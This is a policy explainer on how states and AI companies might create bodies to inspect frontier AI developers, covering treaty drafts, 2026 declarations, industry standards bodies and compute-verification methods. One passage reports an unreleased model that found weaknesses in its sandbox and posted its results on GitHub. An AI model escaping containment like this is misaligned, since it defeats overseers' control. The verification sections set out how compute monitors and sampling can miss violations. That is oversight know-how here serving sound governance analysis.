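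Russia's position is hard to reconcile with an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency. If each state decides on its own controls, international inspectors have no common rule against which to check compliance. If dialogue requires consensus, any participant can block such a rule. The Security Council could in principle impose a common rule on every country, but the United States, China and Russia can each veto its decisions.

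States can use the General Assembly to get around a veto. In 1996, India blocked the nuclear test ban treaty in a negotiating forum that required consensus, so Australia took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority. States then signed the treaty, but the Assembly couldn't make India join. An AI treaty passed this way over American objections would lack authority over most of the companies it was meant to restrain.

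### The two leading powers first

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group, has drafted a detailed agreement for the third route. Its researchers think that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades, until developers know how to build it safely.

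The coalition would start with the United States and China because no halt to AI development would last without them. According to an estimate from late 2025, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if only the United States paused. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the rules elsewhere, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years, so the coalition would aim to include every country.

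An Executive Council would govern the agreement, and a technical body would coordinate the restrictions and checks. The Council's first members would be the United States and China, and it could later add states that have significant power or particular leverage over AI development. Other states could join the coalition without a seat on the Council. Scher and colleagues want few parties on the Council so that the coalition can change its rules quickly.

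In a council of two, a majority requires both members, so each has a veto in practice. If a third member joined under simple majority voting, it and either founder could outvote the other founder, which neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to accept. Each would probably demand a permanent veto before admitting anyone else. Scher and colleagues would also let the two powers verify compliance through their own intelligence, so neither would have to rely entirely on the technical body.

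The limits apply to the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, which researchers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Scher and colleagues suggest these figures:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Coalition must approve and monitor the run |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |

The upper limit is strict. It is a tenth of the 10²⁵ FLOP above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and a hundredth of the 10²⁶ FLOP above which President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required reports. A developer with 100,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that Scher and colleagues use as their unit, would reach the banned level in about seven hours if each chip performed 400 trillion useful operations a second, which is a plausible rate.

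To enforce the limits, the coalition would locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory and prohibit anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the same assumed rate, they would take almost five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP but only about 18 days to pass 10²², so an unmonitored cluster of legal size could carry out training that is supposed to need approval. Inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips until engineers had built tamper-resistant monitoring into the hardware.

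The coalition would also restrict research, since better algorithms would let developers do more within the limits. In permitted medium-sized runs, developers could use only approved methods, and inspectors would treat an unfamiliar algorithm as a sign of forbidden research. Existing AI models would remain in use, and the rules would exempt safe, narrow applications such as self-driving cars.

Scher and colleagues set out stages leading from present conditions to the full agreement, and expect more governments to join as they come to understand the risks. The coalition could offer countries that joined security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. It would deny chips and chip-making equipment to countries that stayed out, and could add economic sanctions and visa bans. It could hold harsher measures in reserve against anyone who still pursued superintelligence. The restrictions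 would end only when conditions were much safer. One possible test is whether researchers have had years of success solving problems in AI alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably act as people intend.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the will for such an agreement, and Washington seems far from it, judging by Kratsios's remarks to the Council. The case for the draft also depends on a bleak view of the risk. A government that shares this view has reason to accept a near-total halt, but one that puts the risk at 1% would give up a great deal for little. Third countries might find the arrangement harder to accept than an allied coalition, because two powers would decide both the rules and who may own a large number of chips. The advantage of the two-power start over the other routes is that the body would inspect both main rivals from its first day.

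### A treaty with a trigger

The MIRI draft would halt the largest training runs as soon as it took effect. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) instead propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which would place a developer under rigorous oversight only when its model exceeded a set amount of training compute. Auditors would then examine the model, the developer's information security and its internal governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could order a pause if it found the risks unacceptable.

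Such a treaty should be easier to sign. A government that thinks the dangers are imaginary has little to lose, since it expects its companies to pass the audits. But the disagreement about risk would return if a company failed an audit, and by then it might have spent billions on the model.

The system would depend heavily on the auditors' judgement, which the MIRI draft largely avoids by prohibiting training runs based on size alone. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that the tests are immature. A small change in how testers phrase a question can greatly alter a model's score. The UK's AI Security Institute has said that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues also report an argument by the researcher Luca Righetti that failing to answer biology questions probably shows a model cannot help build a biological weapon, but answering them well does not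 show that it can help a novice build one. He recommends starting from evidence that would persuade policymakers to pause, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts can do more with the model than without it.

Using existing institutes would save the founders from creating an organisation from scratch. Scholefield and colleagues list institutes or similar bodies in the United Kingdom, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. All belong to the United States or its allies and partners, so a network of them would begin as a version of the allied route. China would have to join on equal terms before it would accept an order to pause.

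There is also no agreed compute threshold at which regulation should start. In the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review, it ranges from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousand-fold difference. Some proposals add further thresholds. Tolga Bilge's draft, for example, would allow only a joint international laboratory to develop models above 10²³ FLOP and would prohibit anyone from exceeding 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. States that chose this design would have to create the laboratory as well as an inspectorate, and somebody would have to inspect the laboratory.

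The trigger would need frequent revision too. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who drafted a treaty with a limit of 10²¹ FLOP, want its members to meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limit. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study compute thresholds, suggest a review every couple of months.

The comparison with the atomic agency is weakest on setting limits. The agency's inspectors use fixed amounts, such as eight kilograms of plutonium, for roughly what a state would need to make one bomb. These amounts depend on physics, so a treaty can rely on them for decades. But the compute needed to make a dangerous model falls as algorithms improve, so the founders of an AI body would have to let some council or technical staff change the limit without a new round of ratifications. Many governments would see that as signing a treaty without knowing its main term.

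Chips also have many more everyday uses than plutonium. Nuclear inspectors can presume that unreported plutonium is serious, but unreported chips might be running a shopping website's recommendations. An AI agency would also have to begin by checking the strongest countries. The atomic agency has mainly checked countries that gave up nuclear weapons, with only limited inspections in the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows to keep them.

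### What governments have agreed

Governments have so far agreed only to consider creating a body. On 21 September 2026, the President of the Republic of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a joint statement by leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. The countries were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. By the next day, when the Dutch government published the statement, the count had reached 21 countries, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

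The signatories asked companies to accept mandatory testing before releasing a model, and independent evaluation by people with enough access to assess the risks. They asked governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also called on UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI passes certain levels of capability. The statement has no deadline or budget, and it does not specify which capabilities would prompt a meeting. The United States, China, Britain, France and Japan were not among the original signatories.

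Those last three signed a different text on 9 November. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine signatory countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Google or any Chinese developer. Civil-society groups such as LawZero and SaferAI also signed, and the declaration remains open to others, as Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) notes.

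The Paris signatories went into more detail than the September signatories but asked for less institutionally, and they neither founded nor proposed an international inspectorate. Developers promised mechanisms to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. They also promised to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them considerable discretion. The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to share information on serious incidents. National authorities would set or recognise the safety standards and oversee compliance, with help from independent evaluators. Internationally, the signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, closer technical cooperation and a shared public repository.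 They also saw value in strengthening existing arrangements for reporting incidents, including between governments, and in exploring whether a "cooperation mechanism" would help.

The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The complaint is fair if the aim is to restrain a developer that refuses to cooperate. Still, an inspectorate would need comparable test results and an agreed way to classify incidents, and these are easier to negotiate before penalties depend on them. Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (Libnanews, 2026). The United States, China and Russia all belong to the G20, so the subject would reach the governments that have stayed out of both texts.

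### Middle powers as hosts, inspectors or builders

Most of the countries behind the September statement are middle powers, with some wealth and diplomatic weight but no leading AI developer. Such countries have often housed international inspectors, including the atomic agency in Vienna and the chemical weapons inspectorate in The Hague. A host can offer secure offices and laboratories outside both rivals' territory and grant inspectors legal immunity for their work.

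Middle powers could also supply the staff. The United States and China would each object to the other's inspectors in its laboratories, but each might accept a team from countries such as Singapore, Switzerland and Kenya. Either rival could still recruit a spy on such a team, and many of these countries depend on American security guarantees or Chinese trade. Both rivals would therefore probably want the right to reject individual inspectors, as states already can with inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency.

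Some middle powers could contribute leverage over the AI hardware supply as well as staff and offices. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies produce much of the memory used in AI hardware. If these countries made sales conditional on inspection, a common body would have influence over buyers that it could not get by issuing statements. These countries also fit the MIRI draft's description of states that might earn a seat on the Executive Council through their leverage over AI development.

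A competing proposal would have middle powers build frontier AI themselves. A memo that Uppsala University (2026) publicised in August proposes that mid-sized economies, which it calls "AI bridge powers", pool compute, energy, talent and data in a multinational partnership to develop competitive models. Otherwise, the memo argues, they must either adopt foreign systems and depend on whoever controls them, or limit adoption and risk falling irreversibly behind.

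Countries that did this would have more to bargain with if the great powers ignored them. They would also become competitors with their own secrets and computing clusters, so Washington and Beijing would have less reason to regard their inspectors as neutral. The partnership's data centres would also have to be open to inspection, and the inspectors might have to come from countries outside the partnership.

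## How AI companies could found a body for themselves

AI companies can appoint their own inspectors without a treaty by founding a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-funded body that sets and enforces rules for its members. In the training case, such a body could be checking the first state's two companies long before their government reached any agreement with its rival. Whether the companies would obey it depends mostly on what they would lose by leaving.

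### How American stockbrokers police themselves

AI executives most often cite the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, or FINRA, as their model. It is a private non-profit with about 3,200 member firms, which trade shares and other securities for customers. FINRA makes and enforces rules for these firms, monitors daily trading for manipulation, and licenses securities professionals, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026).

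FINRA's examiners visit every brokerage periodically, and the riskiest ones most often. They can demand a firm's records and question its staff. If they find a violation, such as overcharging customers, FINRA's lawyers can bring a case before a hearing panel, which can fine, suspend or expel the firm. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that supervises FINRA, and finally to a federal court.

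Some of these powers rest on the members' consent and others on law.

| FINRA's power | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Requiring firms to belong | Federal law since 1983, for nearly every firm that deals with the public |
| Setting fees and rules | Members accept them on joining; the SEC reviews changes and can block them or impose its own |
| Demanding records and testimony | A condition of membership; FINRA cannot subpoena outsiders |
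| Fining | Federal law tells FINRA to discipline violators, but in 2011 an appeals court ruled that it cannot sue to collect unpaid fines |
| Expelling | FINRA decides, and federal law makes expulsion costly; in 2024 an appeals court ruled that FINRA probably cannot expel a firm before the SEC has had a chance to review the case |

A firm pays its fine because FINRA could otherwise expel it, and the law bars an expelled firm from dealing with the public. A broker who is leaving the business anyway has much less reason to pay. If an AI body with no such law behind it expelled Google, Google could still release its next model.

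Membership was also voluntary for brokers at first. Congress authorised associations of this kind in 1938, and FINRA's predecessor began work a year later. Its members could trade with one another at dealers' prices, while non-members had to pay the same prices as the public. Congress made membership compulsory in 1983.

Electricity companies took almost as long. They set up a voluntary council on grid reliability in 1968, after a blackout in the north-eastern United States. Another blackout cut off power to about 50 million people in 2003, and two years later Congress authorized binding standards, with fines of up to $1 million a day. The voluntary stage lasted for decades in both industries, and AI companies do not expect to have that much time.

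### The plan from Google DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a version of FINRA for AI in July 2026. AI companies had just experienced regulation without settled rules. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that the US government had frozen Anthropic's most powerful models overnight with an export-control order, and that Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release. Hoping to avoid the same treatment, OpenAI agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners that the government had vetted.

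In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes that the United States first establish a standards body under federal oversight. Most of the money would come from the industry, and the body would need a lot of it to pay for excellent specialists and enough computing power for large-scale tests. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. Hassabis told Axios that he wanted independent members to be in the majority. He hoped the body would be working before the end of the year.

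The body would next choose a set of benchmarks, or standard tests of ability, to decide which models to cover. It would treat any model that scored above certain thresholds as a frontier model, regardless of its country of origin or whether it was open or closed. (The developer of an open model publishes its weights, the numbers that make it work, so that anyone can download and run it.) Models below the thresholds would be exempt, which should exclude most start-ups and universities from the rules.

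The treaty drafts in the previous section set their limits in training compute instead. A threshold based on ability still covers a dangerous model if better algorithms let developers train it with less compute, but nobody can be sure whether the rule applies to a model until the developer has trained it.

The body would test frontier models for dangerous abilities in fields such as cybersecurity and biology, and for signs that they deceive people or try to get around their safeguards. Federal agencies and national laboratories would help where national security was involved. At first the body would write its tests in consultation with the companies. Later it would write its own tests and keep them secret, because a developer that knows the questions can train a model to do well on them without making it any safer. Hassabis suggests revising the tests about once a quarter at first.

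Companies would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports the period as at least 30 days, but Hassabis's wording makes 30 days the maximum, so a company could take part by submitting its model a week before launch. Once the assessment had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass it before being deployed in the United States.

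Hassabis does not specify who would decide that the assessment had proved effective, or by when. Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists who briefed the Security Council in September, objected to this part of the plan in July. According to Kahn, Bengio understood the pragmatic case for starting with volunteers but wanted a clear route to a mandatory system. He also wanted independent auditors to check whether companies had met the body's standards.

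Hassabis's most ambitious idea, which he gives only half a sentence, is that the body could be responsible for "coordinating a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs" if the situation became serious enough. He gives no trigger, no voting rule and no way to check that a company has slowed down. Checking would be a new kind of work for the body, because testing a finished model shows what it can do but reveals little about what its developer is training next. To verify a slowdown, the body would need evidence from inside the data centres.

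Even the mandatory version would apply only at release. In July, OpenAI described an unreleased model that it had been testing internally in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. Kahn reports that the model spent an hour finding weaknesses in the sandbox, then used them to post its results on GitHub, a public website for code. A review in the last month before release would have come too late to prevent that.

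The proposal was popular within the industry. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI czar and generally an opponent of technology regulation, preferred it to direct government regulation of frontier AI. Dario Amodei wanted something stronger, a federal agency with the power to block a model's release from the agency's first day. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares his idea to the Federal Aviation Administration. Either plan could eventually keep a dangerous model off the American market, but under Hassabis's plan the industry's own body would run the tests, and a company could ignore the results until the tests became mandatory.

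### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

For a time the White House seemed likely to back a federal version. Kahn cites a July Bloomberg report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI standards body under the SEC. Kahn is not quite right that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to oversee self-regulatory organisations, because the futures regulator supervises a similar body for futures traders and the energy regulator supervises one for the grid. But each agency relies on a statute written for its own industry, so Congress would almost certainly have to pass another before the SEC could make AI developers join a standards body.

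The federal plan then stalled. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. The Chinese-language *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李) gives more weight to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. The White House reportedly told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

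Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already discussing a standards body when Amodei publicly called for coordination on 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the joint work three days later, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies intended to go ahead without government oversight. They tentatively called the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

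According to 李, the planned authority would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, specify how companies should carry out the voluntary safety promises they have already made, and accredit independent auditors. With only these functions, it would resemble an accountancy body more than FINRA, because auditors would examine the developers and the authority would decide who was fit to be an auditor.

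The working group had not decided whether the authority should run tests itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests some frontier models, but some members of the group doubted that the center had the resources to keep up. The group had not settled membership either. It did not expect to include Meta or many developers of open models in the first round of assessments, although the rules could cover them later if their models became capable enough. Stan adds that nobody had specified the authority's enforcement powers.

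The group was considering well-known people to lead it, including former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, but had not yet approached everyone on its list. As of early December 2026, the companies do not appear to have launched the authority or published its rules.

Some outside checking may begin without a common body. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, access badges and company laptops. Altman said OpenAI would do the same. This goes further than testing a model shortly before release, because evaluators could see how a company behaves while it develops the model. But a company that grants access voluntarily can also withdraw it. A common body could make access a condition of membership and tell the other members if a company withdrew it.

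### A forum and ten principles

The industry already has a joint safety organisation, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The forum publishes guidance on safety practices, supports research and helps its members share information about threats and vulnerabilities. It has no inspectors and does not penalise members that ignore its guidance. 李 says the new authority is supposed to have more power to get things done and to take part directly in testing. Someone who had worked with the forum was sceptical, saying that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by founding another organisation.

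The Dumfries House Principles are even looser. In September 2026, King Charles III invited AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, ran the confidential discussions that followed. Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) announced the resulting principles on 4 December. They call for AI to serve people and the environment, for prudence in frontier AI, and for human accountability. The foundation says they are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system, and it names nobody to check whether companies follow them.

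It is unclear whether anyone has signed the principles. *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse) cites a BBC report that lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft among the signatories. But the foundation's announcement describes company representatives only as participants, and *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the principles have no list of signatories or enforcement mechanism. Words such as "prudence" are also too vague for an inspector to do much with.

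### Why nuclear operators listened to one another

The American nuclear industry shows that a private body without FINRA's legal powers can still have real influence over companies. On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Little radiation escaped, but the accident damaged public trust in every nuclear plant in the country, including those whose owners had done nothing wrong. By the end of the year, the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company that operated a commercial nuclear plant joined.

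INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years, usually including experienced staff on loan from other utilities. The team spends about two weeks watching people work, and INPO then grades the plant. It does not publish the grades, but it has revealed them at private meetings of the utilities' chief executives. A chief executive whose plant got a poor grade therefore has to face colleagues who know that an accident there could shut down their own plants.

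Poor grades also cost money. The utilities jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires its members to belong to INPO and considers their grades when setting premiums. Federal law also gives the companies a stake in one another's conduct. If an accident causes more harm to the public than the operator's own insurance covers, the owners of all the other reactors must help pay, and they can owe more than $150 million per reactor.

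Finally, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency, can close a plant. This power made INPO's peer pressure much more effective at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, because the plant lost money every day it was closed. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In March 1987 the commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the owner's board a scathing assessment of how the company was run, and the company's two top executives soon left.

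In 1980 the average American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year, and by the late 1990s it had fewer than one. INPO doesn't deserve all the credit, because the commission also tightened its rules in that period. Both INPO and the commission missed serious damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining.

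AI companies have some of the same reasons the utilities had to care about one another's conduct. A disaster caused by one company's model would probably bring restrictions on all of them, and the sudden freeze on Anthropic's models led OpenAI to change its own launch. But the utilities mostly served separate regions, so they lost little by letting another utility's engineers see their plants. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers, so an evaluator on loan from one could learn things at the other worth a great deal of money.

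The insurance would also be difficult to copy. An AI insurer could refuse to cover developers that stayed out of the body, but that would have little effect on a company rich enough to pay for most accidents itself. Congress could make developers liable for one another's accidents, as it did with reactor owners. Until it does, a careful AI company will lose less from a rival's carelessness than a careful utility would lose from another utility's.

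### Whose interests the body would serve

A regulator that depends on an industry for its money and expertise may start to put that industry's interests before the public's, which political scientists call capture. Critics say this has happened at FINRA. Kahn cites Senator Elizabeth Warren's complaint that FINRA favours the brokerages that fund it over the investors it should protect. Brad Bennett, who once ran FINRA's enforcement department, has said that some large firms find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply.

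Suppose proper compliance would cost a firm $20 million a year, and neglecting it brings a one-in-four chance of a fine each year. The fine would have to exceed $80 million before compliance became cheaper. Kahn also cites SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises securities litigation firms. In the first year that FINRA could label high-risk brokerages "restricted", it labeled none, though SLCG thought at least 13 deserved it. SLCG's clients may gain from criticism of brokers, so its count is not neutral, but zero is still surprisingly low for an industry of thousands of firms.

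Hassabis's independent majority on the board is a partial answer, but FINRA's board already has more public members than industry members. Funding may matter more. If companies had to pay a fixed levy, they could not punish the body for an unwelcome result by cutting its budget. The body could also publish each model's test results so that outsiders could see when it had been lenient, although it would have to withhold details that might help someone build a weapon.

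Capture might also produce rules that are strict mainly for competitors. The Straits Times reports that Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who writes them and whom they protect. Developers of open models have particular reason to worry, because passing a test could depend on safeguards that only a closed model has, such as a filter that the developer runs on its own servers.

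American manufacturers have abused safety standards before. In 1980 a private association was about to approve plastic tubing for electrical wiring in its model safety code. Makers of steel tubing recruited 230 people to join the association and vote at its annual meeting, and the proposal failed by four votes. A plastics company sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court refused to exempt the steel makers' conduct from competition law.

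Open-source seats on the board would make that kind of manoeuvre harder, and Hassabis would exempt everyone below the frontier. Exempting powerful open models as well would be hard to defend. The case for testing before release is, if anything, stronger for open models, because a company can withdraw a closed model that turns out to be dangerous but cannot recall copies of an open one from thousands of private computers.

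### When a joint slowdown looks like a cartel

Gomez's word has legal implications. The Sherman Act, the main US competition law, prohibits agreements among companies that unreasonably restrain trade, and anyone whose business is harmed by such an agreement can sue for three times the damage. If three competitors agree to release their next models six months late, their customers get worse products than they otherwise would, though the companies would argue that the delay makes everyone safer.

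The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 1978. A society of engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price when seeking work, because it said price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that the engineers could not defend a restraint on competition by arguing that competition itself was dangerous, and that only Congress could decide whether it was. AI companies that agreed to slow down would rely on much the same argument, though a court might treat a danger on the scale they describe differently.

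The body's penalties could also create legal problems, for example if it told its members to stop renting chips to a developer that had failed an audit. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled against the New York Stock Exchange, which had made its members cut off the private telephone lines of two non-member firms without giving the firms a reason or a hearing. An AI body would at least need fair procedures before it asked its members to stop dealing with a company.

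Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, according to ABC News. He is probably right about much of the authority's planned work. Companies can use the same tests and report incidents in the same format while each decides for itself when to release a model. The legal risk rises sharply if they agree on when to release models or how much compute to use.

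Government supervision can reduce that risk. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that competition law did not apply to the stock exchange's fixed commissions, because Congress had given the SEC the power to oversee them. For emergencies, the Defense Production Act also lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements among companies and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The three companies could start sooner by going ahead without federal oversight, but they gave up much of the legal protection they would need for a joint slowdown. They would also have to satisfy competition authorities elsewhere, including the European Commission.

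### Developers who stay out

A voluntary body can do little about a company that never joins. Zuckerberg and Huang publicly opposed the federal version, and President Trump has called warnings about AI's dangers "hoaxes", as The Straits Times notes. The same month Hassabis published his plan, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that Kahn describes as almost equal to the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. Members that accepted a real slowdown might lose customers to companies that had not agreed to one.

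The members could make the early rules easy to follow. A 30-day review adds little burden if the tests run while a company is preparing the launch anyway, so the company would gain little by staying out. The members could also offer outsiders a benefit for joining, as the brokers' association did with its dealers' prices. For example, an AI body might share warnings about new attacks only with its members, although it would be reckless to hold back a warning that could prevent a disaster.

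The stronger answer is to make the test a condition of selling in the United States, which would cover foreign developers too. Kahn compares this to the regulation of medicines, where many countries rely on the US Food and Drug Administration's decisions. But an American can download an open Chinese model without buying anything, so the rule would also have to bind the cloud companies and websites that host such models. The rule would not cover a model that a government built for its own military, since it would not be for sale.

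Other countries would also find it hard to rely on inspections by a body that American companies founded. In the training case, the body could show the first state's two companies that neither was cheating the other. But the second state would have to take the body's word for this, and would have little reason to trust an organisation that its rival's companies pay for. Before relying on a report that found no cheating, the second state would want to know what the inspectors had been able to see.

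## How the body collects evidence while protecting secrets

The common body in the training case must write a report that both states will believe while revealing as little as possible of what its inspectors learn. Most designs therefore send a company's data into a sealed process that releases only an answer.

### One inspection from start to finish

The inspectors first need a claim that is either true or false. Suppose the five members set their training limit at 10²⁵ operations. Each company might claim that between January and March it trained no model above that limit unless the previous model had passed the biology test. The members also have to define a training run, for instance by deciding whether later training of the same model counts towards its total.

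Next, in the scheme that Baker and colleagues describe, the company declares which large groups of AI chips it owns and what it used them for. The list of chips is not especially sensitive, but the account of their use includes model weights, training data and code, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets.

The company can keep those files on its own premises for now and give the body only a hash of each one. A hash is a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a file. Changing a single character of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody can practically reconstruct the file from its hash. If the company later presents an altered file, its hash won't match the one the body holds.

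Once the body has the hashes, it picks some of the company's computing jobs at random. If the company knew the picks before it handed over the hashes, it could be honest about only those jobs.

The company sends the files for the chosen jobs to a protected facility. Software there compares the files with the hashes and re-runs parts of each job to see whether they produce the declared result. If the company says it used its chips for a week to answer customers' questions, the software can give the same model some of those questions and compare the answers. The software also checks compliance with the rule itself by adding up the operations in each training run and confirming that the previous model passed the biology test.

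Only the verdict leaves the facility. Each verdict is a yes or no, which takes one bit, so verdicts on 10,000 jobs would take up 1,250 bytes. That is far too little to hold the weights of a frontier model, which take up hundreds of gigabytes or more. But even one verdict can be valuable to a rival, for example if it reveals that a company's newest model failed the biology test. The members therefore need to agree on what the body will report as well as how much.

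### Accounting for every chip-hour

Re-running a job can show that the company described it honestly, but not that the company declared all its jobs. To check for undeclared jobs, Baker and colleagues propose compute accounting. The body estimates how much computing a site's chips did in total and subtracts the amount used by the jobs it has confirmed. The remainder must be too small for a violation.

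A site with 100,000 H100s, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second (the rate assumed earlier for the MIRI draft), performs about 10²⁶ operations in 30 days. If the body can account for 95% of them, the unexplained 5% is about half the limit of 10²⁵. After two months, the unexplained operations could include a forbidden run. At a site with a million chips, this would take about six days. The body therefore needs more precise measurements as data centres grow.

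Some of those measurements can come from outside the chips. Sensors can record the chips' power draw, and inspectors can compare it with what the declared jobs should have needed. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a version of this on one Nvidia chip. He clamped a sensor to the chip's power supply and fitted a statistical model to recordings of permitted work, with no examples of training. In a day of test recordings, this monitor detected all 188 episodes of training he had mixed into declared work, typically within about three seconds.

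The result is encouraging for a method that needs no access to code, but it came from one chip running a small model. The result also depends on inspectors first having honest and complete recordings of the permitted work. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,000 false alarms an hour.

Under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, if the technical body can't get enough assurance about some chips, the operator must switch them off, and inspectors must keep confirming that they are off. Checking that a chip is off is much easier than checking what a running chip is doing. But the rule is expensive, since at about $30,000 a chip, 100,000 idle H100s would mean $3 billion of unused hardware.

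### How many jobs to check

Re-running every job would cost a great deal and expose more secrets than necessary. A fairly small random sample can be enough. If a share f of the jobs breaks the rule, each check has a 1 − f chance of landing on an innocent job. The chance that k checks all land on innocent jobs is (1 − f)^k, so the chance of finding at least one violation is

1 − (1 − f)^k.

If 1% of the jobs break the rule and the body checks 300 at random, it has about a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives a more demanding example, in which 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of exposing a company that misreports one record in a thousand. The same 3,200 checks would be enough for a million records or a billion, because the formula doesn't include the total number of records.

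Sampling jobs works poorly if the violation is one enormous job among 100,000 small ones, because 300 checks would have only a 0.3% chance of finding it. The body can instead sample chip-hours, which makes a large job more likely to be picked. At the site with 100,000 chips, a run of 10²⁵ operations would use about 5% of two months' computing, so 60 randomly chosen chip-hours would have a 95% chance of including part of it.

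These figures hold only if a test detects every violation in the jobs it checks. If it detects only half, 300 checks of jobs with a 1% violation rate have a 78% chance of finding at least one violation, instead of 95%. The formula also doesn't account for false alarms, which matter when the body has to act on a finding.

### A data centre that both sides trust

The protected facility has to assure the company that the body can't steal its files, and assure the body that the company can't fake the results. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford University report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes a neutral data centre that the parties to an agreement would build, maintain and secure together. The company would supply its secret files and the body could supply secret tests, but neither could read what the other had brought.

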